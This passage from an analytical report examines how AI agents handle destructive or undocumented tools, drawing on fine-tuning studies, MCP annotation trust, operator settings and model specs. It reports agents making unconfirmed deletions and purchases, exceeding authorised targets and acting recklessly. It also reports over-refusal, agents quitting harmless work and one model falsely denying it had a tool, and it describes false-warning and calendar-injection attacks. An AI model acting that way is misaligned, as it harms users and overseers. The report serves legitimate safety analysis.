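Facts about a tool usually come from its definition, its documentation or the results of earlier calls, rarely from the user, and the agent may give them less weight than it should. This problem may be smaller for tools than for the spa booking, because the model receives a tool definition as text but received the email as a screenshot. Even so, a line in a server's documentation saying that a reset deletes shared files might well be less likely to stop an agent than the same line from the user.

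### Training a small model to confirm

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tried to train the right habit directly. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for email, contacts, a calendar and a task list. Every tool has one of four declared effects, and each effect has a rule:

| Effect | What a call does | Example | Rule for the agent |
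|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes an answer from its inputs | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at data without changing it | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move an event | Read the current data first |
| Destructive | Deletes data, reaches other people or moves money | Send an email | Propose it and wait for the user's confirmation |

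The last category goes by consequences, so it clearly covers sending an email, unlike MCP's `destructiveHint`.

By default the model doesn't see the declared effects, but its instructions state the rules, including one to confirm before any irreversible action. A program checks each run against the declared effects and counts exactly how many destructive calls were unconfirmed.

The researchers mainly used Qwen3-4B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop. They fine-tuned it on about 21,000 examples of tool use, about 6,000 from the simulated office and the rest from public collections. In the office, fine-tuning raised task success from 53% to 99% and eliminated the 94 unconfirmed destructive calls that the original model had made in 498 tasks.

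On tools it had practised with, the model had also learned to fit its caution to the task instead of asking every time. In some test tasks, the user wanted an event cancelled and said there was no need to ask, a situation that the training examples didn't include. The original model completed 32% of these tasks, and the fine-tuned versions completed at least 96%.

Kovalenko and Redchych then gave the same models an online shop with 17 new tools, none of which shared a name or parameter with the office tools. The rules in the instructions stayed the same. The table shows the original model and five training recipes over 547 tasks:

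| Version of Qwen3-4B | Unconfirmed destructive calls | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 74.4% |
| Office examples and public data | 37 | 79.0% |
| The same, without the refusals in the public data | 24 | 82.6% |
| As above, with effect labels shown and some tools renamed | 19 | 83.9% |
| As above but unlabelled, with tasks whose tool was missing | 42 | 77.9% |
| As above but unlabelled, with requests that the available tools couldn't serve | 64 | 73.9% |

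All versions got worse at asking before they spent money, even though most improved at shopping. Each version paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 purchase tasks. When the user objected to the wording of the answer, some paid a second time.

### Why the habit attached to tool names

In the office, the tools that needed confirmation always had the same names. A model can fit every such example by learning to ask before `delete_event` and before sending an email, without learning to ask before irreversible actions in general. Both rules give the same answers throughout the training data, so training doesn't favour the general one. Their answers differ only in the shop, where the narrow rule doesn't cover placing an order.

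Fine-tuning also seems to have weakened the model's habit of asking before making a purchase. The original Qwen3-4B usually asked, but the trained versions usually didn't.

Kovalenko and Redchych tried to fix this by showing the model the effect labels. For one recipe, they wrote each tool's effect into its description and, in a third of the office examples, replaced the tool names with one of two sets of synonyms. The share of purchases completed after a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. Unconfirmed calls fell overall from 24 to 19, but that could be due to chance. They think a third of the examples and two sets of synonyms were too few. Each destructive tool still had at most three names, so the model could reliably use the names and had little need for the labels. They suggest renaming every tool in every example, which nobody has yet tried in this setting.

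Better MCP annotations probably wouldn't be enough by themselves. A label changes what a model does only if the model learned to rely on it in training, and about half of all tools have no label. Caution based on tool names may also fail for `reset_workspace`, because a model that has learned to ask before calling `delete_event` has no particular reason to ask before a reset.

Three other small models showed the same pattern. After training, unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop rose from 1 to 45 for Qwen3-1.7B, from 2 to 6 for Phi-4-mini and from 2 to 39 for Falcon3-3B. But before training these models completed only 8% to 14% of the shop tasks and rarely got as far as a purchase, so Qwen3-4B gives the fairer comparison.

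The models had at most about four billion parameters, and the researchers trained most versions only once. The experiment suggests practice on more tools as a remedy, and leading commercial models, which are far larger, have presumably had much more of it. The results show how confirmation training can go wrong, but not that it has in Claude or GPT.

### Learning to decline, or to do less

Two of the recipes tried to teach the model when not to act, and both had side effects. In the first, a tenth of the office tasks lacked the tool that the request needed, so the right answer was to say so. In the office, the model's success on requests to answer a sender who had never written rose from 19% to 58%. In the shop, however, it made fewer calls per task but nearly twice as many destructive calls without confirmation. Kovalenko and Redchych think that training the model to decline taught it to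 do less in general, including asking for confirmation less often.

Smaller models learned to be even more cautious. Falcon3-3B's calls per shop task fell from 6.2 to 0.01. It committed no safety violations, so it would rank first on a test that counted only unsafe actions, but its task completion rate fell from 35.4% to 17.4%. The tasks it still completed were presumably those in which the right outcome was to buy nothing.

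The last recipe in the table added requests that were on the same topic as the available tools but that none of them could serve. The model learned to decline such requests, and on a standard test it did so as reliably as the original. In the shop, however, it made 64 unconfirmed destructive calls, the most under any recipe. The added examples contrasted calling a tool with declining, and the researchers think this displaced the third option, asking first.

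Training data can also teach refusal by accident. The public collections contained stock replies saying that the assistant had no access to a suitable tool. After training on them, the model answered 374 of 400 simple test questions without calling any tool, and in 255 of those cases it denied having the tool it had just received. The same version was too bold in the shop, where it made 37 unconfirmed destructive calls. The office tests revealed neither the excessive caution nor the destructive calls.

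Training on pairs of good and bad responses produced the most careful version, which made 5 unconfirmed calls. But its completion rate on shop tasks was 16.6 points lower than that of a version with the same amount of ordinary training. None of the 11 trained versions of Qwen3-4B beat the original on both measures.

### A correction that improved both numbers

Yang and colleagues had more success training a separate 14-billion-parameter model to edit an agent's written reasoning just before its next action. The agent then chooses its action again based on the edited text. The training examples included sound reasoning to leave alone, reasoning that was leading to a forbidden action, and needless refusals to reverse.

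Across ten agents, completion of the risky-looking but authorised tasks rose by 18.2 points on average, and it rose for every agent. Safety on the unauthorised tasks rose by 5.4 points on average and didn't fall for eight of the ten. The results for GPT-5.5 show what the training contributed:

| GPT-5.5 | Authorised tasks completed | Unauthorised tasks without unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 28.7% | 99.5% |
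| With an untrained editor | 46.7% | 87.6% |
| With the trained editor | 57.8% | 99.5% |

The trained editor made the agent bolder mainly where it had permission, while an untrained one made it bolder everywhere. One likely reason is that the training examples showed both too much caution and too little on closely matched tasks, so a general rule to do more or to do less would not have fit them.

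The test was much easier than the move from the office to the shop, though. The training and test families were separate, but the researchers built them on the same principle, so the editor may partly have learned the benchmark's style. GPT-5.5's safety score over all four kinds of task also fell, from 99.4% to 95.5%. And permission isn't the main difficulty with an undocumented tool, since a user may be entitled to reset a workspace and still not want what the reset does.

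### Telling an agent to quit when unsure

Changing an agent's instructions takes far fewer resources than training it. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told agents that they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm, needed more information, or didn't know enough to judge the consequences of an action. They tested this on 12 models in 144 risky scenarios where the user's request left out something important. One language model simulated the tools, and another scored each run for safety and helpfulness on scales from 0 to 3.

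Average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The effect varied a lot between models:

| Model | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | +1.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | +0.97 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | +0.33 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.08 | +0.09 | 8% |

Telling models only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17, so most of the gain came from telling them when to quit. The average loss of helpfulness is tiny partly because it combines two groups. The six commercial models lost about 0.10 on average, while the open models, most of which rarely quit, became slightly more helpful.

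Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three-quarters of its tasks and lost almost no helpfulness. The researchers conclude that agents mostly quit tasks they would have got wrong anyway, which is plausible because the original scores were only about 1 out of 3. But every scenario contained a trap, with no harmless versions for comparison, so the study can't show how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon ordinary work.

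An agent instructed to quit whenever it cannot judge the consequences of a tool call could quit very often when its tools are undocumented. It can never judge the consequences of `reset_workspace` from the tool's definition, so if it followed the instruction literally, it would quit every time, even on a scratch workspace it had created a minute before. The instruction is then stricter than the cautious default, because it ends the job. It is more useful if the agent explains why it stopped and the user can answer.

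### Asking again at the last step

A host could instead let the agent work and ask it to reconsider just before it commits to an action. This might help, because models often recognise a danger and then ignore it. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that older models recognised over 98% of risky actions from a short description but avoided fewer than 26% of them when acting as agents. The SEAM experiment found a similar gap in newer models. When DeepSeek models with extended reasoning were shown all the relevant pages together, they said to stop in 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and in only 9% to 15% of the harmless ones. As agents, they still carried out 18% to 51% of the harms.

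Zhou and colleagues tested the idea by copying runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at the page where the next click would confirm the booking. One copy continued as before. In the other, they first asked the agent whether the action on the page should go ahead as it stood. They also separately tested adding one sentence to the agent's standing instructions, telling it to check the screen for anything unsafe before acting.

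| Change | Extended reasoning | Harmful bookings | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question at the last step | Off | −5.3 points | Less than 3 points lower |
| Question at the last step | On | −11.5 points | Less than 3 points lower |
| Sentence in the instructions | Off | −22.1 points | −5.4 points |
| Sentence in the instructions | On | −21.7 points | −2.7 points |

The question came too late to help much. The agent said to stop in 29% to 45% of the harmful tasks when the important fact was on the client record in front of it, but in only 2% to 14% when it had read the fact several screens earlier in an email. The standing instruction applied from the start, when the agent could still act on each fact as it came up.

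Both measures can still be worthwhile. Suppose a harmful booking costs $10,000 and an uncompleted harmless task costs $20, the invented figures used earlier for `reset_workspace`. With reasoning on, the extra sentence saves more than it loses if more than about 1 task in 4,000 would end in harm, and the last-minute question does so if more than about 1 in 1,900 would.

Those gains depend on the agent having read something that reveals the danger. With an undocumented tool there may be nothing to remember, in which case a question at the last step would cause the needless stops without the benefit. It would make more sense to ask the agent what it knows about the tool's effect and where it learned that. An agent with no good answer could look for the source code or ask the user.

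### False warnings

Other people can also exploit instructions that favour caution. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) placed false warnings in material that agents read during legitimate tasks, and counted how often the warnings made agents fail tasks they could complete without them. Xiao compared the agents' normal instructions with a version that told them to put caution first.

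| Model | Normal instructions | Caution first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash completed 96% of the clean tasks under both sets of instructions, so a developer who tested only clean tasks would have thought the extra caution did no harm. These rates come from 51 task pairs with one run each, but a rise from 9.8% to 86.3% is far too large to be chance. The instruction to quit when unsure is similar and may well have the same weakness.

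A small follow-up suggests that some models react more to warning language than to the facts. On seven document tasks with a real restriction, DeepSeek V4 Pro always held back when the text included an explicit warning and never did when the text only described the facts. This difference did not appear in a second set of tasks about publishing, so it may not be general.

Telling agents to check a warning against an authoritative record before stopping is better than telling them to ignore warnings, since some warnings are true. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, this instruction raised Gemini's completion rate from 13% under the cautious instructions to 100%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 73%. In the publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 improved only from 31% to 38%. The method also needs a trustworthy record to check against, which an undocumented tool often lacks.

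### What the newest models do

The leading commercial models rarely carried out the harmful bookings in SEAM. They also left a good deal of harmless work undone:

| Model and setting | Harmful bookings | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (no extended reasoning) | 0.7% | 65.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (low effort) | 0.0% | 78.4% | 20.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (low effort) | 3.6% | 83.6% | 5.6% |
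| GPT-6.1 Sol (high effort) | 0.2% | 24.2% | 1.1% |

At high effort, GPT-6.1 Sol mostly ran out of steps, so its low rate of harm isn't evidence of good judgement. The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is more encouraging because harmless stops fell by about a third and harmful bookings didn't rise. Better-placed caution should produce that pattern, although the two models ran at different settings.

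Developers have begun to report on both errors. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or deleting data. OpenAI's safety overview adds that it handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. But those refusals concern what users ask for, so a model could stop refusing harmless questions and still hesitate over harmless tool calls.

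Anthropic's material on Claude Opus 4.8 mentions both a concern about reckless and destructive actions and a tendency towards over-elaborate refusals. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

Results for GPT-5.6 Sol show why a single score for caution would mislead:

| Test | What it counted | GPT-5.6 Sol |
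|---|---|---|
| ParanoiaEval | Precautions that the evidence had ruled out | 21.0% |
| BLINDSPOT | Refusals of permitted work | 7% |
| BLINDSPOT | Prohibited actions | 2% |
| OpenAI's own test | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% |

In OpenAI's test, the model faced a difficult or impossible task without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its target in the same test. Sol was too careful in routine coding and overstepped when it was stuck, so making it more cautious or less cautious would not have fixed both problems.

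Even a test that counts both errors can misjudge an agent that stops. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had simulated users rephrase 74 browser tasks in their own words, and some of these users asked the agent to check before it sent or bought anything. Of the cases that lost points, 11.2% were ones where the agent stopped as the user had asked and the automatic checker marked the stop as a failure. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question wasn't enough to recover the lost performance. An agent has to know what information it's missing before a question can help, so with an undocumented tool it has to notice that the definition doesn't include what the tool does.

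## How far a tool's origin and the operator's settings should change the default

When a tool's definition doesn't show what the tool does, the host can still use the identity of the server that offers it and any settings from the operator (the company or administrator that deploys the agent). Either could justify different defaults for different tools. For example, the host might ask for approval before running `reset_workspace` from an unknown server but run the company's own version without asking. A server can also label its tools as safe, but the label is useful only if there is reason to believe it.

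### A label that may be false

MCP's designers disagreed on this point. Spahr-Summers doubted that a host could use an annotation it couldn't trust. Hosmer wrote the proposal that introduced annotations, according to Dumbris (2026) in *MCP Tool Annotations*, but he wanted hosts to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title.

The compromise let each host decide how much weight to give a tool's annotations. But according to the Model Context Protocol chapter on tools, hosts "MUST" consider annotations untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each host still decides which servers to trust.

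A false "safe" label does more damage than a false "destructive" one. In the invented example used earlier, one call in 1,000 to a destructive tool is a mistake, each mistake loses $10,000, and a needless question costs $1.50, including the occasional wrongful refusal. If a destructive tool is labeled safe and the host skips the question, the expected loss is $10 per call, compared with $1.50 per call when a harmless tool is labeled destructive. A host can therefore act on a warning from an unknown server, but it needs a reason to trust a "safe" label. Codex already works this way, since a destructive label outweighs a read-only one.

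Hosmer's rule has less of a downside than it seems to, at least in a host that follows MCP's pessimistic defaults. Such a host treats an unlabelled tool as destructive, so ignoring a "destructive" label changes nothing. In a host that treats unlabelled tools as safe, ignoring the label would discard what may be the only warning.

Repeated needless warnings still burden users. Salesforce's *General Best Practices* gives the example of a customer's own query tool that only reads data but lacks a read-only label. Hosts that respect annotations therefore keep showing "are you sure?" prompts before harmless lookups. Attackers can also abuse warnings. Planted false warnings made some models abandon legitimate work, and a hostile server could label everything destructive so that users tire of the prompts before an important one appears.

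### What a safe label is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a host should relax when it sees a safe label. Let d be the chance that a tool is destructive before the host sees the label, m the share of destructive tools that the source wrongly labels safe, and s the share of harmless tools that it labels safe. After a safe label, the chance that the tool is destructive is

dm / (dm + (1 − d)s)

In the repositories that Yao and colleagues classified in full, 21% of tools were destructive. If d is 21% and s is 90%, then 1,000 tools include 210 destructive ones and 790 harmless ones, and 711 of the harmless ones are labeled safe. A careful source that mislabels 2% of its destructive tools as safe would add about 4 dangerous tools to those 711, while a careless source that mislabels half of them would add 105.

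| | Careful source (m = 2%) | Careless source (m = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being destructive before seeing the label | 21% | 21% |
| After a safe label | 0.6% | 13% |
| Without a safe label | 72% | 57% |

The last row applies only to authors who normally label their tools. Servers tend to label all of their tools or none, so if none of a server's tools are labeled, the missing label on `reset_workspace` gives almost no evidence about that tool, and the chance stays at about 21%.

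A host usually doesn't know whether a tool's source is careful or careless, and even a small chance that it is careless makes a safe label much weaker evidence. If there is a 90% chance that the source is careful and a 10% chance that it is careless, the average mislabelling rate is 6.8%. A safe label then lowers the chance that the tool is dangerous to 2%, which is more than three times the figure for a source known to be careful.

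Real labels seem to be weaker evidence than the careful source's. In the data from Yao and colleagues, about 5.4% of the destructive tools and 17.4% of the harmless tools flagged by their simple program carried a safe label. At those rates, a safe label lowers the chance that a tool is destructive from 21% to only about 7.6%. This figure is rough because the rates come only from tools that looked dangerous to the program, and developers may label ordinary harmless tools more often.

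Whether a host can stop asking for approval when a tool is labelled safe depends on how often calls to mislabelled tools do unwanted harm. If one such call in 1,000 is a mistake and the possible loss is $10,000, a host with a perfect reviewer can stop asking as long as the source mislabels fewer than about 18% of its destructive tools. That error rate is probably too low here, because it fits an agent that knows it is deleting something. An agent that believes a tool is read-only will call it just to look something up. If one call in ten to a mislabelled tool did unwanted harm, asking would be worthwhile once the source mislabelled more than about one in 600 of its destructive tools.

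When $50 is at stake, the careful source's label is sufficient even under the worse assumption. A label can therefore reasonably remove prompts where the possible loss is already small, but for a tool that can reach a live database, the host needs better evidence than the tool author's label.

### What each sign of origin proves

Knowing who supplied a tool mainly helps a host judge how far to trust the tool's label. It is much less useful for judging whether the tool deletes anything, and it gives no reason to expect that any loss would be small. A company's own tools may well be the most dangerous ones an agent has, because they can access the company's data.

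| Sign of origin | What it establishes | What it leaves open about `reset_workspace` |
|---|---|---|
| The company runs the server behind a login | Who is responsible and whom to ask | Whether the author considered shared workspaces |
| A familiar server name | Very little, since two servers can use the same name | Who actually runs it |
| A listing in an open registry | That somebody published it | Almost everything about its effects |
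| A valid signature | Who signed the package, and that it hasn't changed since | What the code does |
| Build provenance | Which source code the package came from | What that code does, unless somebody reads it |
| A pinned version | That the package is the one somebody installed or checked | What an online service behind it does |
| A label checked against the code | That the label was accurate at the time | Whether it still is |

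The Model Context Protocol blog mainly distinguishes between a business running its own servers behind a login and a person installing a random server from the internet. Labels from the business's servers can drive policy, while those from the random server are "informational at best". This distinction is sensible, but the business still has to check the labels, because an in-house developer who has always used `reset_workspace` on scratch workspaces may mislabel it as non-destructive in good faith.

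Stacklok (2026), which sells a curated registry of MCP servers, says it verifies a package by computing its cryptographic fingerprint, looking for signatures and attestations, checking them against trusted certificate authorities, and confirming that the build record matches the expected source code. A customer then knows that nobody swapped the package between the source and the machine it runs on, but not whether the source code itself does something harmful, such as deleting shared files.

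A further step is to check each tool's label against its code. Stacklok's chief executive calls this the "natural next step" in an article, but according to the questions and answers at the end, the company already does it for its curated registry. Stacklok has an obvious interest in persuading customers to believe labels only from vetted registries. Checking is still a good idea, because it directly reduces mislabelling. If checks caught nine in ten false labels from the careless source, that source's mislabelling rate would fall from 50% to 5%, and a safe label would lower the chance of destruction to about 1.5% instead of 13%.

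Some labels are hard to verify this way. Stacklok's standard is that someone should prove a read-only tool writes to no external state, which may be easy for a short script that only reads a file. But if `reset_workspace` sends a request to another company's service, the tool's code contains the request, while the deletion happens in the service's code, which the registry may never see.

#### When a tool changes after approval

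The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server's list of tools change over time. A server that supports change notifications should send one when the list changes, but only to hosts that have subscribed. Since July 2026, the specification has also required servers to include with each list a suggested limit on how long a host can reuse its copy. The specification's example is five minutes, during which a host may be working from an old definition.

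The notification also covers changes to the tool list, not to the code behind it. An author can rewrite `reset_workspace` to delete files instead of clearing a cache and leave its name, description and parameters the same, so the definition gives the host no sign of the change. The host could store a fingerprint of each tool's definition and ask the user again when the definition changes. This would take little work and would catch a new description or a dropped label. Catching changed code requires pinning the server's version, which a host can't do when somebody else runs the server online.

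The tools a security team approves can also differ from the ones employees get, because servers may offer different tools depending on the credentials in the request. An inspector with a limited account might never see the tools available to an administrator.

The Model Context Protocol community hasn't settled whether a change to a server after approval is ordinary versioning, a reason to approve the server again, or a security event. The question is on the agenda in the charter of the protocol's security group. The charter also covers packages with misleadingly similar names, unsigned packages, and unpinned dependencies, meaning other code that a package relies on without fixing its version. Pinning `reset_workspace` itself helps little if it downloads the latest version of a file-handling library each time it starts.

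#### Why installing a tool proves little

According to the Model Context Protocol blog, most hosts treat installation as the sign of trust and make no further distinctions. Installing a server shows that the user wants something it offers, but it hardly helps distinguish destructive tools from harmless ones, because people also install servers in order to delete and send things.

A user may also install a server for just one of its tools and get the rest with it. The median server in Afsar's sample had eight tools. If each had an independent 21% chance of being destructive, 85% of such servers would include at least one destructive tool. Destructive tools probably cluster in certain servers, which would lower that figure, but an agent still shouldn't assume that a user who installs a server for its search tool has approved its reset tool.

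Trusting each server separately does not justify trusting them in combination. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Researchers have demonstrated an attack in which a malicious calendar event exploited the combination of a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The attacker only had to write the event, so both tools could come from respectable publishers and have accurate labels.

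### What an operator can set

An operator knows things that no label from the tool's author could contain, such as which database is live and which workspaces several teams share. Claude Code's auto mode shows how an operator can pass this on. Its automated check uses fixed instructions from Anthropic with three parts that customers can edit:

- **The environment** lists the domains, storage and internal services that count as the organisation's own. By default the check trusts only the code repository in use.
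- **Block rules** list kinds of action to stop. More than twenty come with the product, including mass deletion of cloud storage, turning off logging, and changing shared resources that the agent didn't create.
- **Exceptions** permit harmless actions that happen to match a block rule, such as installing a package that the project already declares.

The check goes through the block rules first, then the exceptions, then what the user asked for. For `reset_workspace`, a company could add a rule against resetting any workspace that more than one person uses. That rule would be far more useful than a general assumption about the tool, but the check would also need a way to determine that `shared-main` is shared.

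A list of trusted domains mainly shows whether information is leaving the organisation, so it helps less with deletion. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The check stopped it, and a list of trusted domains is well suited to catching that kind of mistake. But the agent at PocketOS deleted a database held by the company's own hosting provider, which any sensible list would have included.

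Administrators can set the default mode for everyone or turn auto mode off. Garner Health used these settings to give all 550 employees the same default. This spares each employee the decision, but a single mistaken rule then affects all of them.

#### Rules that allow too much

Auto mode suspends "always allow" rules that are broad enough to let the agent run any code, because calls that match them would otherwise skip the automated check. It doesn't edit the user's settings files, and the rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

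A rule that allows only `reset_workspace` would presumably remain in effect because it looks narrow, but the name of an undocumented tool doesn't show how much the rule permits. If the tool wipes whatever workspace it receives, the rule allows the agent to wipe `shared-main`, even though whoever wrote the rule may have been thinking of a cache. An operator could reduce the risk by limiting the rule to particular arguments, such as `atlas-7`, or by letting it expire when the tool's definition changes.

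#### Absolute prohibitions

Auto mode's "hard denies" block an action even if the user asks for it. They include rules against sending code or secrets outside the organisation, and operators can add their own. A user who wants to go ahead has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

The earlier threshold calculation shows when such a rule makes sense. Suppose a reset is worth $20, a question costs $0.50, and reviewers wrongly refuse 5% of harmless calls and catch 13.6% of dangerous ones. For an unlabelled tool with a 21% chance of being destructive and one mistake in 1,000 destructive calls, the chance of harm is about 1 in 4,800. If the possible loss is $10,000, that chance is too small to justify refusing the call or asking this reviewer. If the possible loss is $1 million, refusing is better than asking once the chance of harm exceeds about 1 in 47,000. This tool is well above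 that threshold, so the operator should forbid the call. If the reviewer were perfect, asking would be better than refusing.

An absolute prohibition is a poor way to deal with undocumented tools in general, but it works well for protecting a particular valuable thing. For example, an operator can forbid any reset of the live database without knowing what the tool does to other workspaces.

Permissions on the data can prevent much of the harm an undocumented tool might do. Every call through Salesforce's hosted server runs with the permissions of the person who authorised the connection, regardless of how the tool is labelled. An agent working for someone who can't delete customer records can't delete them either, but it can still delete anything that its user can.

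### When the operator has said nothing

Most operators won't have written a rule about `reset_workspace`. There is a reasonable argument for treating the lack of a rule as permission. The operator chose the server, could have blocked the tool, and presumably wanted the agent to use what it was given. An agent that needs written approval for every action the operator didn't mention also won't save much work.

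Silence is only good evidence, however, if the operator would have spoken up about a dangerous tool. Suppose the operator reviews some of the tools and blocks every destructive one it finds. The chance that an unblocked tool is destructive then depends on how much the operator reviews:

| Share of tools the operator reviews | Chance that an unblocked tool is destructive |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
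| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 95% | 1.3% |

When an operator reviews nearly every tool, leaving a tool's settings unchanged gives the host almost as much information as a careful author's label. Unchanged settings give no information if the operator has never opened the tool list, which must be common with servers that add tools after installation. A host could remove the ambiguity by recording which tools an administrator has reviewed, and then treat tools that were reviewed and left alone differently from tools that were never seen.

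Even a careful review may not help if the tool is undocumented and the operator can't read its code. The operator may then have said nothing about the tool simply because they knew no more about it than the agent did.

An agent can also appear to have permission that no person gave. When one Claude agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives the first one's instructions as though a user had written them. If the first agent decides by itself to reset a workspace, the second sees what looks like a direct request. Claude Code therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with what the user asked for.

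#### Who pays for a wrong guess

An operator who decides how often to ask may not suffer most of the loss. When PocketOS lost its database, the car rental companies that relied on it also had a 30-hour outage. If the operator bears a share α of the loss but pays the full cost of the questions, its own threshold for asking is

p* = k / (cαL)

If a question costs $0.50, the reviewer is perfect and a harmful call causes a $10,000 loss, asking is worthwhile for everyone combined when the chance of harm is above 1 in 20,000. An operator that bears a tenth of the loss will ask only when the chance is above 1 in 2,000. The unlabelled tool has a 1 in 4,800 chance of harm, so that operator will let the call run without asking, even though the people affected would benefit from a question.

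When the operator hasn't specified a setting, the default should depend partly on whose data a tool can reach. Someone running an agent on their own laptop deals with both the prompts and the accidents, and can fairly choose to have no prompts. Colleagues or customers whose work a reset could destroy haven't agreed to that choice, so a host has less reason to treat an empty settings file as permission. Contracts could shift some of the loss back to the operator or the tool's author, but they wouldn't restore the files.

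### Rules that developers write for their models

Model developers also decide in advance how much an operator can change. In its October 2025 Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by their source. Root rules rank highest, and nobody outside the company can override them. OpenAI's system-level instructions rank next, followed by those of developers who build on its models, then those of users. Guidelines rank last, and context as well as instructions can override them. Output from a tool has no authority by default, so a result that includes "no need to confirm later resets" doesn't count as permission.

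The document tells the model to take extra care with tool calls whose side effects are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. It also describes an agent that is told to clean up a desktop and deletes every file on it. To prevent such mistakes, it suggests that the model work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants and ask "clarifying questions as appropriate", which leaves the model to decide when to ask.

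In a March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI says it expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details by itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. The model may choose a folder name that nobody specified, but it should still be careful about what it deletes, even without an instruction to be. OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, but none of the changes named in its *Model Release Notes* is about side effects.

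Anthropic's written rules for auto mode are stricter than OpenAI's Model Spec about what the user leaves unspecified. They count anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion. OpenAI's rules guide the model that acts, while Anthropic's guide a separate model that can block it. A model that asked before every unspecified choice would be tiresome, but a separate check can be stricter because a blocked agent often just has to look for another way. OpenAI also says that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, so an operator shouldn't treat it as a guarantee.

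The Model Spec assumes that a system or developer message lists each tool with "some documentation of its functionality". For an MCP tool, a stranger may have written that documentation. The Model Spec gives quoted and untrusted text no authority, but if a host pastes a server's description into its own instructions without marking it as quoted, the stranger's words could look like the developer's.

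OpenAI gives developers broad latitude partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose business. This argument is stronger for needless restrictions than for missing safeguards, because users notice an irritating prompt right away and can switch products, but they notice a missing confirmation only after something has gone wrong.

The check inside Anthropic's auto mode doesn't treat a user's silence as approval of a deletion. But Anthropic announced in October that it would email enterprise administrators before making auto mode the default for their organisations, so an administrator who does nothing gets the new default. Treating the two cases differently is defensible because an administrator can change the setting back, whereas the deletion is permanent. However, any harm done before the administrator notices the new setting may also be permanent.

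### New labels that nobody has adopted yet

The four existing hints can't express much of what an operator would want to know, and several people have proposed additions. In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol blog listed five open proposals, including labels for secrets and unsafe output, and a scheme by people at GitHub and OpenAI for marking trust and sensitivity. The protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April, set up a group to consider such ideas together. It listed four drafts, two of which weren't on the blog's list.

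One of those two, Tool Resolution, would add checks before a call. The group is also discussing labels that can change from one call to the next, which could help more with an undocumented tool than another fixed label would. If a server could report that resetting `atlas-7` clears a cache and resetting `shared-main` deletes files that six people use, the host could ask for confirmation only before the second. The host would still have to trust the server, and the tool's author would have to do more than fill in four fields, which are already empty for about half of tools.

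The maintainers want each proposal to show what a host would do differently. One of them, Jonathan Hefner, said this wasn't clear to him from an early draft. The requirement is fair, since 39 of the 41 hosts that Yao and colleagues examined didn't respond to the existing "destructive" label.

As of late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol index listed none of the seven proposals on the two lists as accepted or final. The protocol's roadmap of 16 November schedules the next version of the specification for 30 March 2027 and doesn't include safety labels for tools among the named deliverables. The roadmap mentions "primitive annotations", but these describe the intended audience and priority of content, and the maintainers may drop them because few developers use them. Proposals outside the priority areas are still considered, but they wait longer and must meet a higher standard.

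The procedure makes adoption by March unlikely. Model Context Protocol rules normally require a working group to sponsor each proposal. The annotations group is an interest group, which can only make recommendations, though it could start a working group to sponsor the proposal. The proposal would then need a working prototype and votes from more than half of the core maintainers, all before the review window closes in mid-January. A proposal that goes 180 days without a sponsor becomes dormant, but its author can revive it by finding one.

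A company that runs both the server and the host could use the `_meta` field, which MCP tools have for private information, to record whether `reset_workspace` has a backup and which team owns each workspace. Its host could then use this to decide when to ask for confirmation. Other hosts would ignore the field, so it wouldn't help someone who downloaded the same tool from a public registry.
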